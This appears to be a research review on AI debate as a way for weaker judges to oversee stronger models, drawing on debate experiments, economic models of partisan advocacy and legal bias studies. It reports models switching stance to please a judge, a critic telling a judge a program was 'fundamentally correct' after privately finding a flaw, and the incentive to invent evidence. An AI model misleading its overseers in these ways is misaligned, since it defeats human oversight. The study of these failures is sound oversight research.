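A model that chooses its own stance may not choose the one it believes. Before some of their debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its stance after it read a description of the judge, which they had written to conflict with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the stance the judge would like, but they rarely abandoned their belief when the prompt didn't describe the judge. The prompt told them to convince the judge, so switching was a sensible way to follow it. If a critic is trying to win and can choose its side, it could likewise agree with answers the judge already seems inclined to approve.

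### A critic that may agree

In open debate, only the first debater chooses its position. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose too. The critic first declares whether it agrees with the proposer's answer. Each then makes two speeches, neither may change position, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. They can both win, if the answer is right and the critic agreed with it, or both lose. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

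The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges in five combinations. For each judge, they calculated one F1 score for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right with the share of cases of that kind it found. They averaged the two scores so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

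| Debaters → judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Right answers the critic rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% | 27% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 | 88% → 91% | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 | 100% → 100% | 51% | 3% |
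| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% | 37% | 16% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. The extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. When the judges of the two Qwen pairings got a second consultant with its own answer on code, scores rose by two points in one pairing, which was not a significant change, and fell by almost six in the other.

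The pairings in which debate helped differed from the other two in two ways. Their critics were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone, while the other critics had almost no advantage. Their judges also kept checking the answer themselves after a critic had spoken. The second column of figures gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program or working out the rule. With a critic in the transcript, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped doing this and summarised what the debaters had said. Both conditions were missing from the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The figures for checking come from a single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, and no human verified its labels, though a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to dismiss.

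In one transcript, the gpt-oss judge approved a short, faulty program without checking what it did. The program printed 4 when the input was 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic named that input, though it got the program's output wrong. The judge drew up a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0, which the program didn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

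A judge's own checking can also introduce errors. The researchers instructed the Qwen3.5-35B judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the program. Sometimes, when both debaters had correctly approved a program, the judge invented a bug and overruled them. Removing these instructions raised its consultancy score by eight points and hardly changed its debate score, which reduced debate's advantage over consultancy to 7.3 points. With the original instructions and a judge as capable as the debaters, the advantage was 3.3 points. With that judge and without the instructions, it was no longer statistically significant. Removing the instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, so neither version suited both the Qwen and gpt-oss judges.

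Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the answer and this assessment agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who read the whole debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest checking a single answer with fewer resources, by using one critique and no rebuttals. They leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

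That advice may not carry over to critics with an assigned side. The critics in the successful pairings rejected at most 5% of right answers, so the proposers had few false alarms to rebut. A critic told to attack would object to every right answer, and the proposer would have many more false alarms to rebut. The weakest pairing, whose critic rejected 16% of right answers, gives no evidence that replies would be enough. Its later speeches changed 104 of the judge's verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, but the judge's error rate stayed almost the same.

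### When the critic is too agreeable

These critics tended to accept wrong answers, the opposite of the mistake a partisan critic is likely to make. In every pairing, the share of wrong answers they endorsed was larger than the share of right answers they rejected. Their signal-detection thresholds were between +0.3 and +1.0, which means that all five were reluctant to object. They raised very few false alarms compared with GPT-4o in Jin and Chen's tests, but two of them endorsed about half of the wrong answers.

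The prompt encouraged this, even though it didn't assign the critic a side. It described the exercise as a collaborative review and instructed the critic to agree with any reasonable solution. Under its rules, the critic would lose if it disagreed with an answer the judge found correct, although it would also lose if it missed an error.

The critics also tended to accept the proposer's framing of the problem. In at least 85% of the reviewed cases where a critic endorsed a wrong answer, it had checked the answer against the proposer's account of the task instead of the task itself. On one grid puzzle, the proposer had copied the input into the output twice. The Opus critic noticed that a comparable example had no second copy, but it couldn't work out the correct grid, so it withdrew the objection and agreed. The judge tested the withdrawn objection against all the examples and rejected the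 answer, which it would have accepted if the critic hadn't written the objection down.

A chosen stance can also turn into an assigned side once the debate has begun. Elasky and colleagues' summary of the debate about the tree-building program credits the critic with pointing out the correct lower bound of 2n − 1. The full transcript tells a different story. The critic had already agreed with the program when, in its reasoning before its first speech, it worked out the bound and realised that the program might fail. It then recalled an instruction to present its position as correct and not to change it, and told the judge that the solution was "fundamentally correct". The judge built the failing test itself, and marked both the proposer and the critic wrong. (The proposer's next speech brushed aside worries about very small inputs, so some of the critic's reasoning may have reached the other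 participants.)

This critic misled the judge in the proposer's favour, for much the same reason that an assigned critic might mislead it against the proposer. The reviewer that repeated its faulty trace of a correct program was also forbidden to change position. Letting critics choose a stance removes the initial pressure to find fault, but forbidding them to change it brings back some pressure to defend a mistake.

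The study had no condition in which the critic had to attack, so its gains show the effect of adding a critic, not of assigning it a side. An order to attack might have stopped the Opus critic from withdrawing its objection, and might have exposed some of the wrong answers it endorsed. But a critic ordered to attack can never vouch for a correct answer, and the judge would have lost that help. Without a critic, Opus 4.5 often rejected correct grids that it couldn't work out itself. Once it saw the critic's opening assessment, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. Much of the critic's value in that pairing came from vouching for correct answers.

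## When partisan advocates help a judge find the truth, in theory

Economists have used models of courts to study when a partisan's extra effort in searching for evidence compensates for its bias. They specify what each party knows, what it gains from the verdict and what it can do, then work out how each party behaves when it responds as well as possible to the others. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people behave this way. Partisans serve the judge well in some models and badly in others, depending largely on whether they can make things up.

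### Evidence that nobody can forge

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who can hide evidence but can't falsify it. Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a new roof. A surveyor has graded the roof from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The builder holds the signed report and wants the judge to think the grade is high.

If the judge took silence to mean an average roof, grade 3, the builder would show a 4 or a 5 and hide a 1 or a 2. But a sceptical judge realises that a silent builder has at best a 3. Grades 1 to 3 average 2, so a builder with a 3 is better off showing it. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, so a builder with a 2 shows it too, and in the end the judge reads silence as a 1. Economists call this unravelling. The judge learns the truth from a single interested party, but must know that the builder has the report and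 which outcome he wants.

A naive judge who always treats silence as a 3 needs the homeowner's help. If the homeowner has the same report as the builder, she shows it when the grade is 1 or 2, and the builder shows it when the grade is 4 or 5. When the grade is 3, neither gains by showing it, and the judge guesses correctly. Milgrom and Roberts found that strongly opposed interests can make up in this way for a judge's lack of sophistication or background knowledge. Competition alone isn't generally enough, since two parties who both wanted a high grade would both hide a 2.

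Silence is harder to interpret when a party may have nothing to show. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what the judge should believe after hearing nothing from a party who wants that belief to be high:

belief after silence = [(1 − p) × π + p × F(s) × m(s)] / [(1 − p) + p × F(s)]

Here π is the judge's prior belief, p is the chance that the party has evidence, and s is the weakest evidence it would disclose. F(s) is the chance that its evidence is weaker than s, and m(s) is the average belief that such evidence would justify.

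Suppose a judge starts out 50% confident in a party's claim, and the party has evidence half the time. If that evidence is equally likely to justify any confidence from 0% to 100%, the party will disclose it only when it would leave the judge above 41%, because the judge ends up at 41% if the party stays silent. If the party has evidence nine times in ten, the judge finds silence more suspicious and drops to 24%, so the party hides much less.

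In this setting, a second party doesn't change what the first one discloses, so the judge gains another source. That changes once disclosure has a cost, such as lawyers' fees or the loss of a trade secret. Suppose the cost is high enough that a party discloses only if doing so raises the judge's belief by at least ten percentage points. The party in the example now hides anything below 52%, and the judge's belief after silence is about 42%. If an opponent is also going to report, a party holding evidence worth 52% expects that report, on average, to move the judge from 42% towards 52%. Its own disclosure therefore gains it less, so it has less reason to disclose. Both parties disclose less than they would alone, and the judge can be worse off with two opposed parties than with one.

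A penalty for hiding evidence has the opposite effect. If the penalty is worth ten points, the party hides only what is below 32%, and the judge's belief after silence is again 42%. The party now expects an opponent's report to pull that belief down towards 32%, which makes hiding less attractive. Adding an opponent therefore gives the judge another source of evidence and also makes the first party disclose more. Kartik and colleagues present their results as a qualification to Shin (1998), which argued for adversarial procedure on the grounds that it brings out information.

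### Paying for the search

In these models, the parties already have all the evidence they will ever get. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider who will look for evidence in *Advocates*. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate this model in *Sequential Advocacy* before extending it, and a small example shows how it works.

A minister has to decide whether to raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for raising it and, independently, evidence for lowering it. If only one kind turns up, the minister follows it. If both or neither turn up, the limit stays as it is. Looking for either kind costs an investigator $100 of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The minister can't see how hard anyone worked. A contract can be based on the decision, which is public, but not on the evidence, which outsiders would have trouble verifying.

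Suppose the minister hires one investigator and pays only if the limit changes.

| Investigator searches | Chance that the limit changes | Profit if a change pays $500 | Profit if a change pays $1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| One side | 40% | $100 | $400 |
| Both sides | 48% | $40 | $400 |

The second search costs as much as the first but raises the chance of payment by only eight percentage points, because evidence on one side cancels evidence on the other. If the payment is $500, the investigator searches one side and stops. The payment must reach $1,250 before searching both sides is as profitable as searching one, and the minister then expects to pay $600 for $200 of work.

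In general, a lone investigator who must plan both searches in advance has to be paid at least K / [x(1 − 2x)], where K is the cost of a search and x is its chance of success. As x approaches one half, the payment grows without limit. Once x reaches one half, the second search no longer raises the chance of a change, and no payment is large enough. The problem is worse if the investigator sees the first result before starting the second search, because after finding something he would be spending $100 to put his own fee at risk.

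The minister can avoid the problem by hiring two advocates, one to argue for a higher limit and one for a lower limit, and paying each only if her side wins. An advocate who searches wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A payment of K / [x(1 − x)], or about $417, for a win therefore gives each advocate an expected $100, which equals the cost of her search.

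Beniers and colleagues show that the order of the searches matters too. If both advocates have two periods to search and one finds evidence in the first, the other can no longer win outright, so she has no reason to continue. The minister can keep her searching by also paying her when the limit stays the same, but then she sometimes gets paid for doing nothing. It is cheaper to let one advocate finish before the other starts. The minister then pays the second advocate for keeping the limit as it is if the first has found evidence for a higher one, and for lowering it if not. Either way, the second advocate wins whenever her search succeeds, so $250 is enough. But the process takes longer or leaves each side less time to search.

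The argument for advocates depends heavily on the minister's inability to pay for evidence directly. If the minister could pay $250 for each piece of evidence, a neutral investigator would search both sides for an expected total of $200, the same as the two advocates would cost. But *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the analysis to payment for information and argues that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they work as advocates.

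An advocate's search for evidence is of limited use if she hides what she finds. In Beniers and colleagues' version, advocates can neither forge nor conceal evidence. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study a single adviser who can conceal it. She wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The further apart their opinions are, the more effort she puts into finding evidence, partly because she hopes to persuade and partly because the decision maker may hold her silence against her. But she also reveals less of what she finds. The best adviser for a judge may therefore disagree enough to search but not so much that she hides most of the results.

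### When exaggeration has a price

Partisans who can exaggerate may still be useful if exaggerating costs them something. Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, study a plaintiff and a defendant who both know the true damages, x. The plaintiff wants a large award and the defendant a small one. Each can claim any amount, but a claim costs

γ + κ × (claim − x)²

where γ is the fixed cost of testifying and κ sets the price of distortion. One reason for the second term is that expert witnesses charge more the further they have to stretch the truth.

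Suppose the true damages are $100,000 and κ = 0.05, with money measured in thousands of dollars. If only the plaintiff testifies, and the judge corrects every claim by the same amount, each extra thousand he claims adds a thousand to the award. The cost of adding another thousand rises by 0.1 for each thousand already added, so he stops when the exaggeration reaches 10, or 1/(2κ), and claims $110,000. The judge expects this, subtracts $10,000 and awards the right amount. The exaggeration costs the plaintiff $5,000, but he would lose more by claiming honestly, because the judge would subtract $10,000 from an honest claim too.

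When both parties testify, the judge corrects each claim and averages the results. An extra $1,000 in the plaintiff's claim now raises the award by only $500, so he exaggerates by 1/(4κ), half as much as he would if he testified alone. He claims $105,000 and the defendant, for the same reason, claims $95,000. The judge corrects both to $100,000. Each party spends $1,250 on distortion, and together they spend half what the plaintiff would have spent testifying alone. Hearing both sides therefore costs less whenever the fixed cost of testifying is below $2,500.

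This only works if the judge is right about how much each side exaggerates. Suppose the plaintiff finds an expert who will distort the facts at half the usual price, and the judge doesn't know. The plaintiff now claims $110,000, while the defendant still claims $95,000. The judge corrects the claims by the usual amounts, to $105,000 and $100,000, and awards the average, $102,500. The error is small because the plaintiff has an opponent. Without one, he would have claimed $120,000 and received $110,000.

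The judge can see that something is wrong, because the claims are $15,000 apart instead of $10,000. But the gap shows only the total exaggeration. The judge would see the same two claims if the damages were really $105,000 and the defendant had hired the cheap expert. If both sides exaggerated by an extra $5,000, the errors would cancel. But if plaintiffs usually have the cheap experts, awards will be too high on average, however many cases the court hears.

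In this model, the parties never both testify when the choice is theirs. Suppose the judge expects damages of about $100,000 before hearing anyone, and testifying has a fixed cost of $2,000. The plaintiff then testifies only if the true figure is at least $102,000, and the defendant only if it is $98,000 or less. In between, both stay silent and the judge awards $100,000. Both testify, with smaller exaggerations, only when the judge orders them to. Emons and Fluet count this as inquisitorial procedure even though the witnesses are partisans.

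They compare the two procedures by adding the cost of testimony to the harm done by wrong awards. Letting the judge decide whether to hear testimony works better when accuracy matters very little, because she can refuse to hear anyone, and when it matters a great deal, because she can insist on testimony. Letting the parties decide works better in between, because they testify only when the truth is far from what the judge expected. But when testifying is cheap, spending on distortion is high, and the judge knows little beforehand, ordering both parties to testify is better however much accuracy matters.

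Damages can be averaged because they are an amount, but many verdicts are not amounts. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models a judge who must choose between two options, such as opening a bridge or keeping it closed. Two opposed parties again know the truth and face larger penalties for larger distortions. The model allows an outcome in which the judge always chooses correctly, but only if the judge interprets unexpected reports as parties deliberately harming their own case, which is a strange assumption. If the judge has more sensible beliefs, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the judge is sometimes wrong.

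If the two parties are evenly matched, the judge follows whichever report is more extreme. Suppose a bridge is safe if its score is above zero, and its true score is −2. If the owner reports +5 and an objector reports −4, the judge follows the owner, because +5 is further from zero, and opens an unsafe bridge. The parties limit their exaggeration because beyond some point a lie would cost more than the verdict is worth. But when costs rise faster and faster with the size of a lie, as in Emons and Fluet's formula, parties are more likely to tell large lies than small ones.

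### Selective evidence and the right to reply

A party can also mislead by choosing which true results to present. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) asked whether juries can interpret evidence that each side has produced selectively, and in 2001 they compared how evidence is produced under adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. A simple example shows why selection may do less harm than one would expect.

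A court wants to know what share of a shipment of bolts is defective, and the true share is 30%. The seller and the buyer each test 100 bolts and report only the results that help them. The seller typically reports 70 sound bolts and the buyer 30 defective ones. A naive judge who adds up the reports finds 30 defective bolts in 100, which matches the true share even though each side hid the results that hurt its case. A neutral tester who reported all 200 results would do only slightly better, with a typical error of 3.2 percentage points instead of 3.5.

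The cancellation depends on both sides testing the same number of bolts. If the buyer can afford to test 300 bolts and the seller tests only 100, the buyer reports about 90 defective bolts and the seller about 70 sound ones, so the naive judge concludes that 56% of the shipment is bad. A judge who knew how many bolts each side had tested could correct for this, but neither side has to disclose that number.

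Parties can also attack the other side's evidence instead of finding their own. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) studies this with a set-up similar to Shin's. In its main numerical example, a plaintiff and a defendant dispute a fact that is equally likely to favour either of them. Half the time, the only evidence is a document that points the right way in 70% of cases. In the other half, there is also a second document that settles the matter. Each party chooses how much effort to put into searching, and a successful search finds all the evidence that exists. Parties can withhold documents but can't forge them. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so he loses if neither side presents anything.

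A plaintiff who finds a favourable first document and an unfavourable second one presents only the first. If the defendant has also found the second document, she produces it and wins. If she hasn't, she can cross-examine him to make the judge suspect that he is hiding something. Cross-examination is imperfect, so some honest plaintiffs will look as if they are hiding evidence. The plaintiff's own lawyer may then get a chance to repair the damage with further questions, called redirect examination.

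Fluet and Lanzi calculated results for two kinds of questioning. The second kind more readily suggests concealment, whether or not there was any.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds evidence | Defendant finds evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail questioning | Concealing plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only, first kind | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
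| With redirect, first kind | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
| Cross-examination only, second kind | 76.3% | 13.3% | 64.6% | 99.4% | 71.7% |
| With redirect, second kind | 82.7% | 38.4% | 18.8% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

Cross-examination on its own exposes most of the plaintiffs who are hiding something, but it still makes decisions worse. With the first kind of questioning, in about 302 of every 1,000 cases where the plaintiff has found the evidence, he presents only a favourable first document and the defendant has nothing to counter it. The plaintiff is honest in 250 of these cases and is hiding the second document in 52. Cross-examination causes 110 of the honest plaintiffs and 44 of the concealing ones to fail.

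Of the 110 honest plaintiffs who fail, 77 deserve to win, since the document is right 70% of the time. The other 33 deserve to lose, as do the 44 who fail and were hiding something. The judge rules against all 154 and is right in 77 cases and wrong in 77, so ruling for all of them would have been equally accurate. The split is even because the defendant's lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail. She makes the questioning harsher until a failure is only just convincing enough to win her the case, and at that point it doesn't help the judge decide who deserves to win.

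Questioning also discourages both sides from looking for evidence, which causes the loss of accuracy. The defendant searches less because she can attack the plaintiff's document instead, and the plaintiff searches less because the evidence he finds is less likely to win.

Letting the plaintiff's lawyer reply restrains the cross-examiner. If her questions are so harsh that many honest plaintiffs fail, the lawyer can pick out the weak failures and explain them away, so the cross-examiner does better to ask only questions whose results will survive a reply. In the same 1,000 cases, about 12 honest plaintiffs and 24 concealing ones now fail, and the judge is right to rule against roughly 28 of those 36. The result is the same as if the judge had asked the questions herself. But questioning with a right of reply isn't always better than no questioning. With the second kind of questions, decisions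 were correct 76.0% of the time, slightly less than the 76.8% without questioning, because the plaintiff still searched less.

### Where AI debate departs from the models

Milgrom and Roberts's model assumes that nobody can fake a claim, and this is the assumption that fits AI debate worst. An input that crashes a program is almost as hard to fake as a signed report, because the judge can run the program on it. But almost half of the mistaken objections that Jin and Chen classified alleged a faulty algorithm, often without naming an input that would make it fail. A judge who can't check such a claim can't rely on it the way they could rely on a surveyor's report.

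Forgery undermines Dewatripont and Tirole's argument more seriously, because the payment meant to reward searching for evidence can reward inventing it instead. In the speed limit example, suppose an advocate can invent evidence for $20 and the minister believes it one time in five. If her opponent finds nothing 60% of the time, she can expect to collect $50 (0.2 × 0.6 × $417) and keep $30, while an honest search only breaks even. A critic trained on verdicts faces the same choice between searching honestly and inventing evidence.

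A developer who can reliably tell real flaws from invented ones has less need of advocates, because the developer can reward a neutral critic for each real flaw. The case for an advocate is therefore strongest where flaws are hard to reward directly but also hard to fake, and it isn't clear how much of AI debate meets both conditions. The model also relies on a third outcome, the status quo, for when the evidence on the two sides cancels out, and a judge who must call a program right or wrong doesn't have that option.

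Kartik and colleagues make the doubtful assumption that the judge knows how often each party has evidence to disclose. A judge who can't read code probably wouldn't know how often a critic finds a bug and keeps quiet about it. Debates also impose a kind of disclosure cost, because speeches are short and each point takes up space that another could have filled. When disclosure has a cost, adding an opponent can make both sides disclose less.

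Emons and Fluet's result depends on lies being hard to produce or heavily penalised. A language model writes a false sentence as easily as a true one, so unless something penalises falsehood, κ is close to zero. If κ in the damages example fell from 0.05 to 0.005, each side would exaggerate by $50,000 instead of $5,000. Vaccari notes that no information gets through when the parties' interests conflict and lying takes no effort and carries no penalty. In AI debate, the penalty for a false objection has to come from the risk that the opponent refutes it or from the rules for rewarding critics.

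Their judge also knows how far each side exaggerates. In a debate with assigned sides, the judge can know which side the critic favors, but how much the critic exaggerates is harder to know and may change each time the developer trains it further. Most debates force both systems to speak, though, which halves the exaggeration in Emons and Fluet's model.

Froeb and Kobayashi assume equally skilled advocates, and so do Fluet and Lanzi, whose model lets both lawyers draw on the same range of questions. This is the assumption to question. AI debate can meet it more easily than courts can, since a developer can use two copies of one model, while litigants often can't afford equally good lawyers. But equally able debaters may still have unequal tasks. A critic can claim in one sentence that a loop runs once too often, and the proposer may need a page of tracing to show that it doesn't. If the judge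 loses track halfway through, the right of reply won't restrain the critic much.

Fluet and Lanzi also assume that witnesses answer questions truthfully, which a debater trained to win may not do. Even so, their result is another reason to keep the proposer's reply when the critic is told to attack. Elasky and colleagues suggested dropping that reply from single checks. A critic told to attack resembles the cross-examiner, who gains whenever she discredits an honest witness, and the reply is the main restraint on her in the model.

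## What experiments on adversarial and inquisitorial fact-finding found

The economists' models describe parties who calculate perfectly. Since the early 1970s, researchers have put people, mostly students, into simulated disputes to see which procedure works better. Each experiment changes one or two features, such as how many people present the evidence or who asks the questions, rather than reproducing a whole legal system. Experiments whose results seem to conflict often changed different features.

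### Two presenters and a prior belief

In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested the legal theorist Lon Fuller's claim that adversarial presentation keeps judges from deciding too early. Damaska describes the experiment in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. College students acted as judges in the case of a man who had used force against an attacker in a tavern brawl. They decided whether he had acted in lawful self-defence after hearing fifty short statements of fact, half of which suggested that he had and half that he hadn't.

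The researchers led some of the judges to expect guilt by first telling them about a series of other cases in which such force was mostly unlawful. Diamond and Zeisel describe this step in *Book Review* (1977), their review of the book that collected these experiments. The researchers then varied the presentation. In the adversarial version, two students sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the 25 statements that helped that side. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all 50.

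The number of presenters made no significant difference to judges who started with an open mind. Judges who expected guilt reached significantly more guilty verdicts when they heard one presenter than when they heard two. The gap was widest halfway through, when they had heard only the incriminating statements. Both groups heard the same statements, so the difference must have come from who read them out. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount statements from someone they know to be partisan, but listen less critically to a single presenter who seems balanced.

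Damaska doubts that the experiment compared the two procedures. The defining feature of inquisitorial procedure is a judge who questions the witnesses, but the judges in both versions only listened. They also had no evidence to weigh, because the researchers gave them the facts as settled. In Damaska's view, the experiment compared two ways of summing up a case. Since the case had no correct verdict, nobody can tell whether the judges who resisted their expectation of guilt were more accurate. A procedure that produces fewer guilty verdicts may prevent some wrongful convictions without reducing the total number of mistakes.

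It may even have been reasonable for judges to follow the expectation they had formed from earlier cases. Suppose those cases suggested that such force is unlawful seven times in ten. A judge who then hears balanced evidence should still think it 70% likely that this defendant acted unlawfully, because balanced evidence gives no reason to change that estimate. The two presenters may simply have made judges pay less attention to what they had learned about similar cases. In an AI debate, a judge who knows that nine programs in ten are sound should likewise think a program 90% likely to be sound when the arguments on both sides look equally good.

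Damaska proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and list every fact visible in the film. People who had watched it would testify, perhaps along with a planted false witness. Some judges would question the witnesses themselves, others would listen while lawyers questioned them, and the researchers would check each judge's findings against the list. This would take a lot of work with human witnesses, but programs with hidden tests already give AI researchers a similar record of the truth.

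### The weaker side searches harder

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), the same team next studied how lawyers gather evidence. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a very similar tavern case. Over five rounds, the students bought facts from the experimenter with points that they believed would affect their earnings. Each extra fact cost more than the last. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

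Half of the students worked for a client, and their pay depended partly on winning. The other half worked for the court. They had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and were told that their pay didn't depend on the result. The researchers also controlled what the students found, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favoured their side. (For students working for the court, the "side" was only a label for one of the parties.)

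| Share of facts favouring the lawyer's side | Facts bought by lawyers for a client | Facts bought by lawyers for the court |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Having a client made students search harder when they were losing, but not overall. Both groups bought about 22 facts on average across all three conditions.

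The students working for a client reported almost nothing that hurt their side, while those working for the court reported the facts in roughly the proportions they had found. When two partisans faced each other over evenly balanced evidence, their selections cancelled out, so the judge would have received an even mix. But when the evidence ran 25 to 75 against one side, the mix that reached the judge was about 36 to 64.

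The extra searching is enough to explain this shift. In these contests, the lawyer with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, about seven of them favourable. The lawyer with the stronger case bought 17, about thirteen of them favourable. If each lawyer passed on only the favourable facts, the weaker side would supply seven of the twenty facts the judge received, or 35%. If both had bought the same number, it would have supplied 25%. Partisan search changed the mix of evidence but barely changed the amount, since the judge received between 18 and 20 different facts under every arrangement.

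Lind and colleagues see a possible benefit in this. The evidence that turns up first may be unrepresentative by chance, and a lawyer who keeps looking can correct it. But if the first evidence is a fair sample, evidence that favours one side by three to one will favour it by less than two to one when it reaches the judge. In a theoretical model by Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), adversarial decisions also favour the party whose interpretation of the evidence is less likely. The 1973 experiment can't show whether the shift helps, because it measured the evidence and not the verdicts. Some students also had no real opponent, so the researchers paired them up afterwards to work out what a judge would have received.

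A critic told to attack a sound program has the weaker case. If it behaves like these students, it will search harder for flaws than it would in a flawed program, and a judge who doesn't know this will think the program more doubtful than it is. Diamond and Zeisel objected that real lawyers have many cases and may give up on a weak one to work on others they can win. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a model of legal practice, but it applies less to an AI critic that handles one debate at a time with its own computing budget.

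The researchers also paired a lawyer for a client with a lawyer for the court. The evidence then shifted towards the client whatever the starting mix. The share favouring the client rose from 50% to 60%, from 25% to about 33%, and from 75% to 88%. A debate has a similar imbalance when the proposer has to defend its answer but the critic is free to agree. Elasky and colleagues' critics erred in the proposer's favour, although their prompt also encouraged them to agree.

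Students working for a client passed on slightly more facts that hurt the client's case when their opponent was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues suspect that competition made the students misread bad facts as good ones, since those who passed on more unfavourable facts also tended to overestimate how much of the evidence was on their side. Diamond and Zeisel think the students may have deliberately disclosed damaging facts before the opponent could, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record.

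### Investigators who take a side

The 1973 experiment measured what partisans looked for and what they passed on. Simon, Stenstrom and Read asked whether being assigned to a side also changes how investigators interpret the evidence they have. According to O'Sullivan's *The Legal System's Structure and Objectivity* (2008), 300 people of varied ages and backgrounds investigated a student accused of academic dishonesty. The researchers randomly assigned them to work for the prosecution, for the defence, or for the judge and both parties, and told them to be fair and unbiased. Everyone reviewed evidence for and against the accusation.

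The prosecution's investigators were considerably more likely than the defence's to believe that the student was guilty, and the neutral investigators fell in between. The partisans also distrusted the opposing investigator and expected to be distrusted in return. Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *The Adversarial Mindset*, found the same pattern in two experiments that did little to establish the roles. They call this distrust "otherside bias", the belief that opponents distort the evidence as much as one does, but in the opposite direction.

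*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) gives a better idea of how large the gap can be. It describes a classroom exercise in which 391 students at two leading American law schools acted out a Supreme Court hearing in an insider-trading case. They worked in groups of three, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one acting as the judge, and then predicted who would win in the real court. More than 50% of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The share among students acting as judges was again in between.

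In most of the classes, students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Spamann found a larger gap in those classes than in one where students had known their roles for five days, although that class also had different reading material. In two semesters, half of the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but it had no detectable effect.

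Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tried to remove every reason to remain partisan. They assigned 149 students in Bonn to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a case of theft from a company safe. The students read six pieces of evidence on each side and spent 20 minutes outlining a speech. They then predicted how real German judges had decided the same case, and earned €5 if they were right. The prosecution interns predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than the defence interns, and their average estimate of the probability of guilt was 16 points higher.

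The researchers also measured how the students' view of the evidence changed. Before the case, students rated similar clues in everyday stories. For example, they judged how far to trust a bystander who was 95% sure of having seen someone deliver flowers. They rated the clues again afterwards. The bias came mainly from giving less weight to evidence against their side. In another experiment, participants made the prediction to prepare for a plea bargain. The bias remained, even though a biased prediction would have hurt the side they represented.

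Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment on expert witnesses had no neutral group. Simon's team and Spamann did include one, and the neutral participants fell between the two sides, as one would expect if both sides had moved. However, the neutral group isn't necessarily right, and Spamann notes that only one side may be biased.

Spamann also cites a remedy that worked. In a 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, participants who had to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating showed no bias. This takes more effort than reading a reminder, which may be why it worked. But the participants played parties to a dispute, and advocates might react differently.

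*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a research review, suggests that adversarial roles skew people's beliefs, judgements and interpretations of evidence. Taking a side can also change the evidence itself. In each of two simulations, about 50 students watched a film of a fight, and other students acting as lawyers then interviewed them. When the witnesses testified a week after seeing the film, the testimony of those with a partisan interviewer leaned towards that interviewer's client. Damaska had warned that witnesses fill gaps in their memory with what the interviewer seems to expect. AI debate about a program or a proof mostly avoids this problem, because the text doesn't change when a critic reads it.

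### Who knows what to ask

Economists have run the most direct comparison of accuracy. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) set up disputes between "Mr. Right", who ought to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who ought to lose and knew a hidden fact that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled which facts came out, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the fact-finding and the parties were only witnesses.

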